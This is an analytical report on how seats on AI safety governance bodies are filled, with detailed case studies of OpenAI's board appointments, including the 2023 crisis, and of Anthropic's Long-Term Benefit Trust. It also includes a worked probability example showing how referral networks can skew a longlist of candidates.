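# How people are chosen for AI safety governance seats, and how else they could be chosen

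## The seats, their powers and who may fill them

AI safety governance is the work of judging and limiting the risks of advanced AI. It takes place inside the companies that build the systems, in government institutes that test them, and on expert panels that advise states. A safety seat is a place on any board, trust, institute or panel that does this work. Who fills these seats matters a great deal, because the power to halt a release is useless if the people who hold it cannot recognise a dangerous model or are unwilling to oppose the company that built it.

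Paul Christiano has held safety seats at two competing AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, announced that he was joining its board. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which governs safety and security practice across OpenAI. In 2023 Anthropic named him among the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose members elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Christiano works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

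How Christiano came to the OpenAI seat is much less clear. The Foundation's announcement covers his career and quotes praise from the board's chair, Bret Taylor. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he accepted because he sees a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term and thinks OpenAI could reduce it considerably. Neither text names the person who first suggested him, the other people the board considered, or anyone who turned the seat down.

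### Three kinds of seat

Company boards and trusts have the strongest formal powers. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records the terms on which the state let OpenAI restructure, the OpenAI Foundation's board alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, and it can remove them. OpenAI Group PBC is the operating company, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission). OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand safety measures up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. *Not For Private Gain* (2026), a review by lawyers at two advocacy groups, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally requested a delay. The appointing authority, meaning the person or body with the formal right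 to fill a seat, is the Foundation's own board, so sitting directors choose new ones.

Anthropic's trustees elect four of the company's seven directors and choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It is hard to establish from outside whether the trustees have other powers, because the trust agreement is not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article in German, reports that the trust can stop company decisions, while Anthropic's own account from 2023 mentions a right to be notified of certain major actions.

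State AI safety institutes test models and advise on safeguards. A bad test result does not by itself keep a model off the market. Its effect depends on how the company, or a minister with other legal powers, responds. Ministers and senior officials appoint people to the leading posts. When the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, expanded its leadership in April 2024, SiliconANGLE (2024) listed two officials from elsewhere in government, two academics and Christiano.

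Expert panels and advisory councils publish assessments and advice. The best-known examples are the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and the European Union's panel of independent experts. In both cases, an official body picks members from people who answered an open call. Their members cannot delay a release or dismiss a director, although the EU's experts can send a formal warning to the regulator.

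### From an empty seat to a name

Any selection has five steps, even if no one writes them down: defining the seat's powers, term and required qualifications; compiling a longlist of candidates before any interviews or background checks; vetting the candidates; choosing among them; and later deciding whether to renew or remove the holder.

Different people can control different steps. State attorneys general did much to define a seat like Christiano's. As a condition of the restructuring, OpenAI promised that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, would stay off the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had still not named the second such director, and that the two directors it had added in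 July sat on both boards. Christiano fits the description because the Foundation's announcement makes him only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) put him on both. But the published terms gave the attorneys general no say over who was longlisted.

Most of OpenAI's directors must be independent. Under the California memorandum, this means that they are not employees and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, "in the determination of the PBC Board". The board therefore applies this independence test (a rule for deciding whether a person's ties disqualify them from a seat or a decision) to its own members. It has not published the standard it uses or the names of the directors who pass, and Not For Private Gain asked for both.

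Renewal and removal get less attention than the original choice, but they recur. Anthropic's trustees, for example, serve one-year terms. Seats also open when people resign. Tino Cuéllar, a Stanford law professor, became a trustee in January 2026 and has since stepped down to take a job at Anthropic, whose board he had been helping to choose.

Five methods cover nearly all the ways of getting from an empty seat to a holder.

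| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Co-option | Sitting members choose new members or their own successors | The OpenAI Foundation's board; Anthropic's trustees |
| Direct appointment | A minister, official or executive chooses, without an open competition | Leadership of the US AI Safety Institute |
| Open nomination | The choice falls on names that anyone, or any of a wide class of bodies, may put forward | UN and EU expert panels |
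| Election | A wider group, such as shareholders or employees, votes | Directors of an ordinary company |
| Sortition | A lot decides, with or without quotas and qualification rules | Trial juries |

Official wording can mislead. Anthropic wrote that future trustees "will be elected by a vote of the Trustees", which is co-option, since only existing trustees vote. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, so the company chose the people who would go on to choose most of its directors. Selection methods can also be combined. For example, a panel can accept nominations for its longlist from anybody and still leave the final choice to one official.

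### Ties and homophily

A tie is a past or present link between a candidate and the people who select them or the people they would oversee. It may come from work, money, friendship, family or a shared institution. Homophily is the tendency to associate with and recommend people like oneself.

Suppose the chair of a school parents' association needs a treasurer. She asks two friends, each of whom suggests a parent from their own child's class, and she picks the one she knows slightly from work. Her acquaintance with him is a tie. Homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, explains why both names came from the friends' children's classes and why nobody thought of the parents who work nights and are never at the school gate. No one has behaved badly, and the new treasurer may be excellent.

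A disclosure form would show whether a candidate knows members of the committee, but it would not detect homophily, the tendency to choose people like oneself. A candidate can be a stranger to everyone on a committee and still share its members' training, type of career and opinions. An appointing authority that checks only for ties can therefore end up with a board of unconnected people who all think alike.

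The pool of AI safety specialists is small, and they notice each other's connections. In the comments under the LessWrong copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, one critic announced that they were resigning from Constellation, a research centre and shared workspace for AI safety in Berkeley. The critic called Christiano's worldview the single biggest influence on Constellation's strategy. Another commenter doubted this because their impression was that Christiano had gone largely quiet in those circles after he joined the government. The thread can't establish how much influence he had, but it does show that his peers consider a shared institution relevant to a board appointment.

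### Standards for judging a selection

Six standards matter, and few selections do well on all of them.

Competence is the ability to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, or at least to question the people who claim they can. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, lacked independence from those overseen when OpenAI (2024) made him one of the four directors on its new SSC in May of that year, because he was helping to oversee himself. Under the 2025 terms, the committee's chair cannot be a director of the company. Range of views is a property of the whole body, so nobody can assess it one candidate at a time.

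Legitimacy with those affected is an awkward standard for company seats. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI's are "all of humanity". Most people have no vote on the OpenAI Foundation's directors, and the closest they have to a say is an attorney general who can bargain over the rules.

The speed of selection matters when a seat is empty. When Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, joined Anthropic's board, the company announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority. By early October 2026, according to loops, one of the trust's four seats was vacant. The trust lost its majority, because three directors chosen by the trust now sat with three chosen by the shareholders, and the chief executive broke any tie. Anthropic had spent a year searching for its first trustees.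 If the search for a new director took as long, management would hold the deciding vote for that whole year.

A selection procedure resists capture if, over the years, it keeps the overseen company, or any single faction, from gaining control over who sits on a body or how its members judge. Even if every member passes an independence test when appointed, the body can still gradually be captured if all the candidates keep coming from one source.

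Competence and independence conflict most often, as Christiano's appointment clearly shows. At OpenAI he did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. Few people know better how such training can go wrong, but he learned much of this as an employee of the company he now oversees. When he left, he signed its standard exit agreement, which came with a promise not to disparage OpenAI. Commenters on LessWrong pressed him about the agreement, which he had not discussed in public before. He replied that he holds no OpenAI shares and held none when he joined the government. One commenter who had raised the concern found his explanation reasonable. The critic who left Constellation argued that affiliation with OpenAI has repeatedly led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with less integrity.

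His conduct since then counts somewhat in his favour. In November he argued on a podcast that the labs should pause work on better training methods until they can protect the results from theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A director under the company's control would be unlikely to say this. But he was speaking as a private citizen, and he exercises the seat's power inside the committee, where outsiders cannot observe him.

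The same conflict affects Christiano's other post, as a government adviser. A note under the OpenAI Foundation's announcement commits him to recuse himself (stand aside because of a tie) from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This protects CAISI's independence, but it leaves an institute whose job is to evaluate models with an expert on its staff who may not evaluate any. An appointing authority can reduce the trade-off by filling some seats with insiders who know the technology and others with people who have no ties to the company. It cannot solve the problem by vetting a single candidate more carefully, because an insider gains the knowledge and the ties through the same years of work.

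### What reaches the public record

Organizations usually make public who was selected, but not who was on the longlist, who declined, or why one finalist was preferred to another. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board* (Kahn, 2026) reported one such selection in October. Anthropic did outline the search for its first trustees, which involved interviews, and said the board was looking for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. Most people who get as far as an interview would meet criteria that broad, and Anthropic did not say how many candidates there were.

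There are decent reasons to keep candidates' names private. A serving official or chief executive may refuse to enter a search if a leak could damage their position, and unsuccessful candidates may not want the result made public. But an appointing authority could give outsiders much of the information they need without naming anyone, by publishing how many people were on the longlist, where the suggestions came from, how many people it approached and how many refused.

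Knowing who refused a seat would be especially useful, because a press release announcing a former employee's appointment would be the same however widely the board had searched. If six people with no link to the company turned the seat down before the board approached the former employee, the board searched widely and the seat has a problem, perhaps too little pay or power. If the board asked only the former employee, its search was too narrow.

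## Finding names: how OpenAI's board members were recruited

OpenAI's board is a partial exception to this secrecy. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Emails and testimony from the case show a good deal about where names came from, though they don't include a full list of candidates for any seat. For most of the board's history, new directors seem to have come from circles that someone at OpenAI already belonged to.

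### The founders and their first big donor

In June 2015, before OpenAI had a name, Altman emailed Musk a plan for it. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he proposed five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The five would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" when the answer wasn't obvious. Altman added that whoever ran the team probably shouldn't sit on the governance board. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

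The first longlist had five names for five seats, all of them rich technology founders. Of the five, only Altman and Musk became directors. By October, Altman was suggesting that he and Musk start a "Safety Board" and add three others over the following year. He called the board the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he wanted a board of three, with the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever as the third member, and bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber's reconstruction from tax filings and archived web pages, lists two directors when OpenAI launched in December, Altman and Musk. Altman became chief executive in 2019 and kept his board seat, despite his earlier advice.

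In 2017, while considering a for-profit company, the founders argued by email about how many directors each of them could appoint, and hardly at all about who those directors might be. Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. Musk wanted the right to appoint four. Three of six seats would have let him block any decision but pass none alone, while four of seven would have given him control of the board. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve, or to sixteen "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". Every member was to have a deep understanding of technology, at least a basic understanding of AI, and sound morals.

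Brockman and Sutskever feared that Musk would end up with "unilateral absolute control" over the technology. Musk told the jury that he had expected his majority stake to shrink fast, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. But Altman testified that when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. The talks collapsed. In January 2018, Musk complained that the board was "very weak" and needed highly credible people. A month later, he was no longer a member.

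In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI safety, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's founder, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. According to a reader's comment under Loeber's timeline, the seat agreement was for three years. This was the easiest route onto the board for an outsider to understand, because everyone could see that Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's candidate and that the grant had come with him.

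The money may also have given Karnofsky more influence than his vote did. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk who later became an OpenAI director, reported that Altman had told her Karnofsky was "irked" by the for-profit plan and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Her account is secondhand, so it's weak evidence of what Karnofsky offered, but few other directors could have made such an offer.

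### Executives, investors and a former colleague

After Musk left, most new board members came from technology and investment. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, joined in March 2018. Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora and had been Facebook's chief technology officer, followed in April. Sue Yoon, who had worked at another venture firm, joined in September, and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley in November. Zilis, who had invested in AI start-ups for Bloomberg's venture arm, joined later. The main exception was Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman and CIA officer, who joined in May 2021.

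Personal acquaintance is the most likely explanation for most of these choices, but the public record doesn't prove it. Loeber found no announcement of Hoffman's or Yoon's appointment and nothing about how McCauley came to join. It is also unclear when Zilis joined. An OpenAI blog post of March 2019 listed her as a director, but the company's new home page, published the same day, listed Yoon instead. The tax filings don't list Zilis until 2020.

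Recruiting this way is quick. D'Angelo took his seat two months after Musk left. This approach also brings in people with business interests of their own. Hoffman eventually stepped down, citing possible conflicts with his investments. D'Angelo stayed while building Poe, a chat platform that partly relied on OpenAI's models and partly competed with them. Loeber considered this too close a conflict. Several of McCauley's fellow directors were investors, though she said in a recorded deposition that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI when she joined because she thought its structure could resist pressure from investors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

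Helen Toner's appointment in 2021 looks like a succession within one network, though that is an inference from the documented events. Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, had previously been on staff at Open Philanthropy. She joined the board on 8 September 2021. Karnofsky resigned that autumn because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. Between October and November, OpenAI replaced his name with hers in the list of directors on its website.

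Loeber inferred from this that Karnofsky had picked Toner to take over his seat, and described the seat as apparently permanent. The reader's comment about a three-year agreement undercuts the claim that the seat was permanent. If the agreement ended in 2020, Karnofsky could have recommended Toner but had no right to install her, and the other directors must have accepted her. He plausibly did recommend her, but it is doubtful that the seat belonged to Open Philanthropy in 2021.

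Loeber also objected that Toner and McCauley both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation funded largely by Open Philanthropy. He expected two directors so closely linked to vote together, and in November 2023 they did. But D'Angelo and Sutskever, whom Loeber doesn't place in that circle, voted the same way, so the link can't fully explain the vote.

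### The deadlock of 2023

At the start of 2023, OpenAI had nine directors. Hoffman left in January, Zilis in March and Hurd, who was running for president, in July. Six remained: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. They didn't fill any of the three vacant seats. In November, Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in the *New York Times* that the directors had vetted four candidates for one of the seats but couldn't agree on any of them.

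The argument was partly about whether to add a specialist in AI safety. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) summarises *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's book about Altman. In this account, Toner and McCauley felt they lacked the technical depth to judge how risky OpenAI's models were, and the board spent a year deadlocked over which safety expert to add. Altman and Brockman "repeatedly blocked" candidates, including Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The digest is second-hand, garbles several names, including Cotra's, and gives no explanation from Altman or Brockman.

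Cotra knew AI safety, which Toner and McCauley felt the board was missing, but there was also a reasonable case against her. She would have been the third director with a background at Open Philanthropy, whose founder was now married to a founder of OpenAI's closest rival. The directors who wanted more safety expertise were also looking among people they knew.

Testimony at the trial helps explain why they wanted it so badly. McCauley said that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). A director who can't rely on the chief executive's account of a model, and can't assess the model herself, needs a colleague who can assess it.

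Each departure also changed who could choose the next director. In *OpenAI #12*, the commentator Zvi counts five of the original nine directors as loyal to Altman, not including Sutskever. The table below includes Sutskever on Altman's side until November and assumes that a simple majority of sitting directors could appoint or remove a member.

| Stage | With Altman | Others | What a majority could do |
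|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 6 | 3 | Altman's side could fill a seat |
| After Hoffman left | 5 | 3 | Altman's side could fill a seat |
| After Zilis left | 4 | 3 | Altman's side could fill a seat |
| After Hurd left | 3 | 3 | Neither side could fill a seat |
| If Toner had then left | 3 | 2 | Altman's side could fill every vacancy |
| After Sutskever changed sides | 2 | 4 | The others could dismiss Altman |

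The board was split three against three. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted, argued that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint like-minded directors until his majority was permanent. On this reading, the two sides had been unable to agree on a new director because both knew that a one-seat majority could be made permanent.

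In October 2023 Altman tried to get Toner off the board. She had co-written a paper praising Anthropic for delaying a product and criticising the rush that ChatGPT's release had set off. Altman emailed colleagues that he had reprimanded her. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and he wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". That is a real concern for a company under investigation, but a board that can't tolerate published criticism from a director will struggle to recruit independent directors.

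Three votes out of six would not have removed Toner, so Altman needed either her resignation or a fourth vote. He told some directors that McCauley, whose vote would have been the fourth, had said, "Helen's obviously got to go," according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for The Star's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023). Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* reported that McCauley called the claim "absolutely false" when other directors asked her about it. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations". On the witness stand in 2026, Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and described himself as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

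On 16 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed the document dismissing Altman, according to The Verge (2026). Toner testified that they acted because of a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause. Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had supplied some of the complaints but testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" in firing him.

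The vote count explains the stalemate after July better than it explains the months before. Until Hurd left, Altman's side had a nominal majority and still added nobody. Zvi, a harsh critic of Altman, attributes this to incompetence. Perhaps the directors wanted consensus, or the sides were less united than the table suggests. It is doubtful, for instance, that Zilis was an Altman loyalist. She was close to Musk, and she testified that she had raised concerns about the launch of ChatGPT and a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested.

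Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed or had a suitable replacement. One more Altman supporter would not have blocked the firing vote itself, since four votes are still a majority on a board of seven. Two more would have produced a tie and saved him. But one more would have broken the earlier deadlock over appointments by four votes to three, and the vote to fire him might then never have happened.

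### Five days of bargaining

The directors who fired Altman couldn't keep the company together without him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. By 19 November the directors had agreed in principle to step down but hadn't done so, and they were vetting possible successors, as Fortune (2023) reported. Altman was also insisting on changes to the board, so for a few days he and the directors compiled a longlist of candidates together.

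A *New York Times* investigation, reprinted in the *Honolulu Star-Advertiser*, describes how several of the names came up. The board encouraged adding Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and everyone soon accepted him. Altman's camp proposed Penny Pritzker, a former US commerce secretary, and Diane Greene, who co-founded the software company VMware, but the two sides couldn't agree on them. D'Angelo then suggested the former treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Altman liked the idea. D'Angelo, Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and others each questioned Summers about AI and management.

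They had a deal by the end of 21 November. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would form the new board, and Altman would return as chief executive without a seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. The outgoing directors had pushed to keep D'Angelo, partly so that someone on the board would remember what had happened.

Altman made real concessions by giving up his demand for a seat and accepting an independent investigation into his conduct. But he had an effective veto over the people who would oversee that investigation, which no ordinary independence test would allow. McCauley said in a deposition that when the board had considered Taylor for a seat earlier, she had worried about how deferential he was to Altman.

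A candidate who must be acceptable to two hostile camps does best with a large reputation and no known position on their dispute. This put safety specialists at a disadvantage, because the camps disagreed partly about safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI risk at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she was concerned the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, but the careers of Taylor and Summers support her concern.

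### Appointments from 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 the board grew from three directors to seven. Altman regained his seat, and the other new directors were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Zvi remarked that Altman was "one very solid vote for Sam Altman" and that the important question was who the other three were. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June and was immediately placed on the new safety committee, according to OpenAI. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August. He was the first of the new directors with technical expertise in AI safety, and his research includes ways of breaking AI models' safeguards. Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure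 investor, joined in January 2025.

This board has drawn less on start-up investors than the board of 2018 to 2021 did, and more on people who have run very large institutions. The two appointments of July 2026 continued the trend. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) links them to a possible stock market listing in 2027. David Vélez founded Nubank, Latin America's largest digital bank, and Robin Vince runs the American bank BNY. Both had worked at Goldman Sachs, Vélez before founding Nubank and Vince for 26 years, including time as chief risk officer (康, 2026, *OpenAI 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理*). Nothing indicates that they knew each other there or that this influenced the choice, but the overlap shows that a board can recruit from different continents and still choose people with some of the same training.

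Taylor praised both men for using technology to reshape financial services and said that their experience would help OpenAI serve more businesses and individuals. Such statements are the closest thing to published criteria, but they are a poor substitute because the chair writes them after the choice is made and can tailor them to the person chosen. The OpenAI Foundation was more specific when it announced Paul Christiano's appointment in September. It said it values directors who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" and called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. The announcement does not mention a search firm.

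The attorneys general of California and Delaware influenced this last choice, though as far as anyone has disclosed, they did not suggest a name. OpenAI still had an obligation to them to appoint a second director who would stay off the company's board, and it appointed Christiano the month before the deadline. A regulator that defines a seat tightly enough can rule out many of the people a board would usually consider, but the board still decides whom to approach.

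### How referral fills a longlist

Referral can greatly change the make-up of a board even if nobody favours a friend at the final vote. Suppose 1,000 people are qualified for a safety seat, and 100 of them belong to one professional network. The people compiling the longlist mostly know members of that network, so each member has a 9% chance of being named, while each outsider has a 1% chance. The longlist would then include about nine members and nine outsiders, so the network would supply about half the names despite making up only a tenth of the qualified people.

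Now fill five seats from this list at random, which is as fair as the final choice could be. Three seats make a majority. Since half of the names belong to the network, the chance that its members take at least three seats is 50%. Without referral, each seat would have a 10% chance of going to a member, and the chance of a majority would be:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is about 0.9%. The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five seats going to the network. Nearly all of the distortion happens before the first interview, and vetting the finalists more strictly would not correct it.

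The figure of nine is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. If members were three times as likely to be named, they would make up a quarter of the longlist and win a majority about 10% of the time. If they were still nine times as likely to be named, but half of the longlist came from a search that didn't favor them, their share would fall to 30% and their chance of a majority to about 16%. An appointing authority could also limit people from the same network to two of the five seats.

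The network's share of qualified people is harder to estimate, and for AI safety it may matter most. The example assumes 10%. If the field is so small that one network includes 40% of the people who can judge a dangerous model, its members would win a majority about 32% of the time even without referrals. A board with many members from that network would then be weak evidence of a narrow search, so anyone judging such a board first has to estimate who was qualified.

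A majority of seats doesn't give a network a majority of votes unless its members also think alike. On OpenAI's 2023 board, the two directors with links to the Centre for the Governance of AI needed two others to get anything done. The example also assumes that members are chosen at random from the longlist. Real selectors tend to prefer candidates they have heard good things about, which would push the network's share of seats above its share of the longlist. Finally, the example treats the multiplier as fixed, but on a board that chooses its own members, each new director brings their own contacts to the next search.

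## Letting members choose their successors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses co-option for the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who in turn choose members of the company's board. The trustees have been choosing people since 2023, long enough to leave a record, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made many of the rules public.

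### How someone becomes a trustee

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021. The trust was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to search for trustees and have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. Anthropic's board then picked the first five trustees.

The trustees have made every later choice. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the rules from the final prospectus, the document that describes the company to people buying its shares. Sitting trustees fill the trust's five seats by majority vote for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

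Short terms and majority voting let a faction take over quickly. Suppose three of the five trustees always vote together. When either of the other two finishes a term, the three can replace that trustee with an ally. Within a year they could hold all five seats, and no later vote of the trustees would remove them. Longer terms would slow this down, as would requiring four votes out of five. Vacancies speed it up, because if only sitting trustees count, two people are a majority when only three seats are filled.

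Anthropic also has a part in choosing trustees, though accounts of its role differ. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who worked on the design, describes a duty to consult the company's directors and chief executive. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". According to Zinner, the prospectus requires advance notice to the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Giving notice is a lighter duty than consulting, since the trustees don't have to ask for the committee's views. Neither duty gives the company a veto, but both let it object before an appointment takes effect, and trustees who depend on management for information would hesitate to ignore an objection.

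Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, which hears about new trustees in advance. Nasdaq-listed companies normally need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt because the independent trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", and it used the exemption to give Amodei her place, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

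### What the trustees control after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asked who can refuse when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's mission. The answer depends on how the seven board seats are divided.

The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays no dividends and exists to elect directors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to prepare for the listing. Under that statement, the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board's "authorized members". Authorized members are seats, filled or vacant, so the trust isn't guaranteed a majority of the directors serving.

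One of the trust's four seats, held by a "designated" director, has different rules. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the trustees need the nominating committee's approval to elect this director, or to remove them without alleging misconduct. If the committee refuses, it can put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The S-1 creates Class E stock for employees other than the founders, which votes only on limited matters and earns nothing.

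Shareholders elect the other three directors, and Anthropic's seven co-founders control that election because they jointly own a single share with 50.1% of the general vote. If they can't reach a majority among themselves, their votes follow those of ordinary shareholders. Amazon and Google each own more than 13% of the company, according to Zinner, but their shares have no vote on general matters.

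The trustees can therefore fill three seats without anyone's agreement, and the founders can fill three. The seventh seat decides who has a majority, and if the trustees and the committee disagree about it, the employees choose between them. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with Altman against the board in 2023, so such an alliance is easy to imagine. However, many employees joined Anthropic out of concern about AI's dangers and might trust the trustees' judgment over management's, although they also own shares in the company, unlike the trustees.

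Stockholders may also be able to change the trust itself. In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders alter the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The threshold would rise as the trust gained power, but the company gave no percentages. loops found no such provision in the company's charter in early October 2026 and inferred that it was in the trust agreement. If the failsafe counts votes the way a general election does, stockholders cannot now reach a supermajority without the founders. The trustees would then be well protected against outside investors, but would have little protection if the founders won those investors over.

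The trust's power will grow once most of the founders have left. Their special share will then disappear, and the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. By that time, today's trustees or their chosen successors may have picked every trustee.

Some of the rules have been hard to find. A "voting agreement", separate from the trust agreement, was still unpublished in early October, and loops pointed out that it might bind the trustees to elect directors in particular ways. The rules on terms and appointments later appeared in the listing documents. Anthropic has not disclosed how the trustees compile a longlist, who suggested the people they appointed, or whether the company has ever objected to a candidate. An obvious place to report this is the trustees' closing commentary in the *Public Benefit Report*,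 which Anthropic plans to publish every year (Anthropic, 2026).

### The nine trustees

Nine people have served on the trust.

| Trustee | Background when appointed | Joined | Left | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Global health; head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving | |
| Jason Matheny | Security and technology policy; head of the RAND Corporation | 2023 | December 2023 | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
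| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 | April 2024 | Joined the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Global development; head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 | By October 2026 | Unclear |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism; interim head of Effective Ventures US | 2023 | By October 2026 | Unclear |
| Richard Fontaine | National security; head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving | |
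| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law; former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026 | Became an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics; former dean of science at Harvard | October 2026 | Still serving | |

Most of the first five trustees had links to AI safety or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long treated advanced AI as a major threat. Christiano was an alignment researcher, and Matheny had spent years on catastrophic risks from technology. Robinson ran one of the movement's central organizations. Bahl and Shah came from the kind of evidence-based global health work the movement supports, and Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good they do per dollar.

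Of the original five trustees, only Shah remains. The four later trustees came from national security, law, economics and physics. Mowshowitz says the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The S-1 still lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise. But the trust has had no member whose main work is alignment since Christiano left in April 2024.

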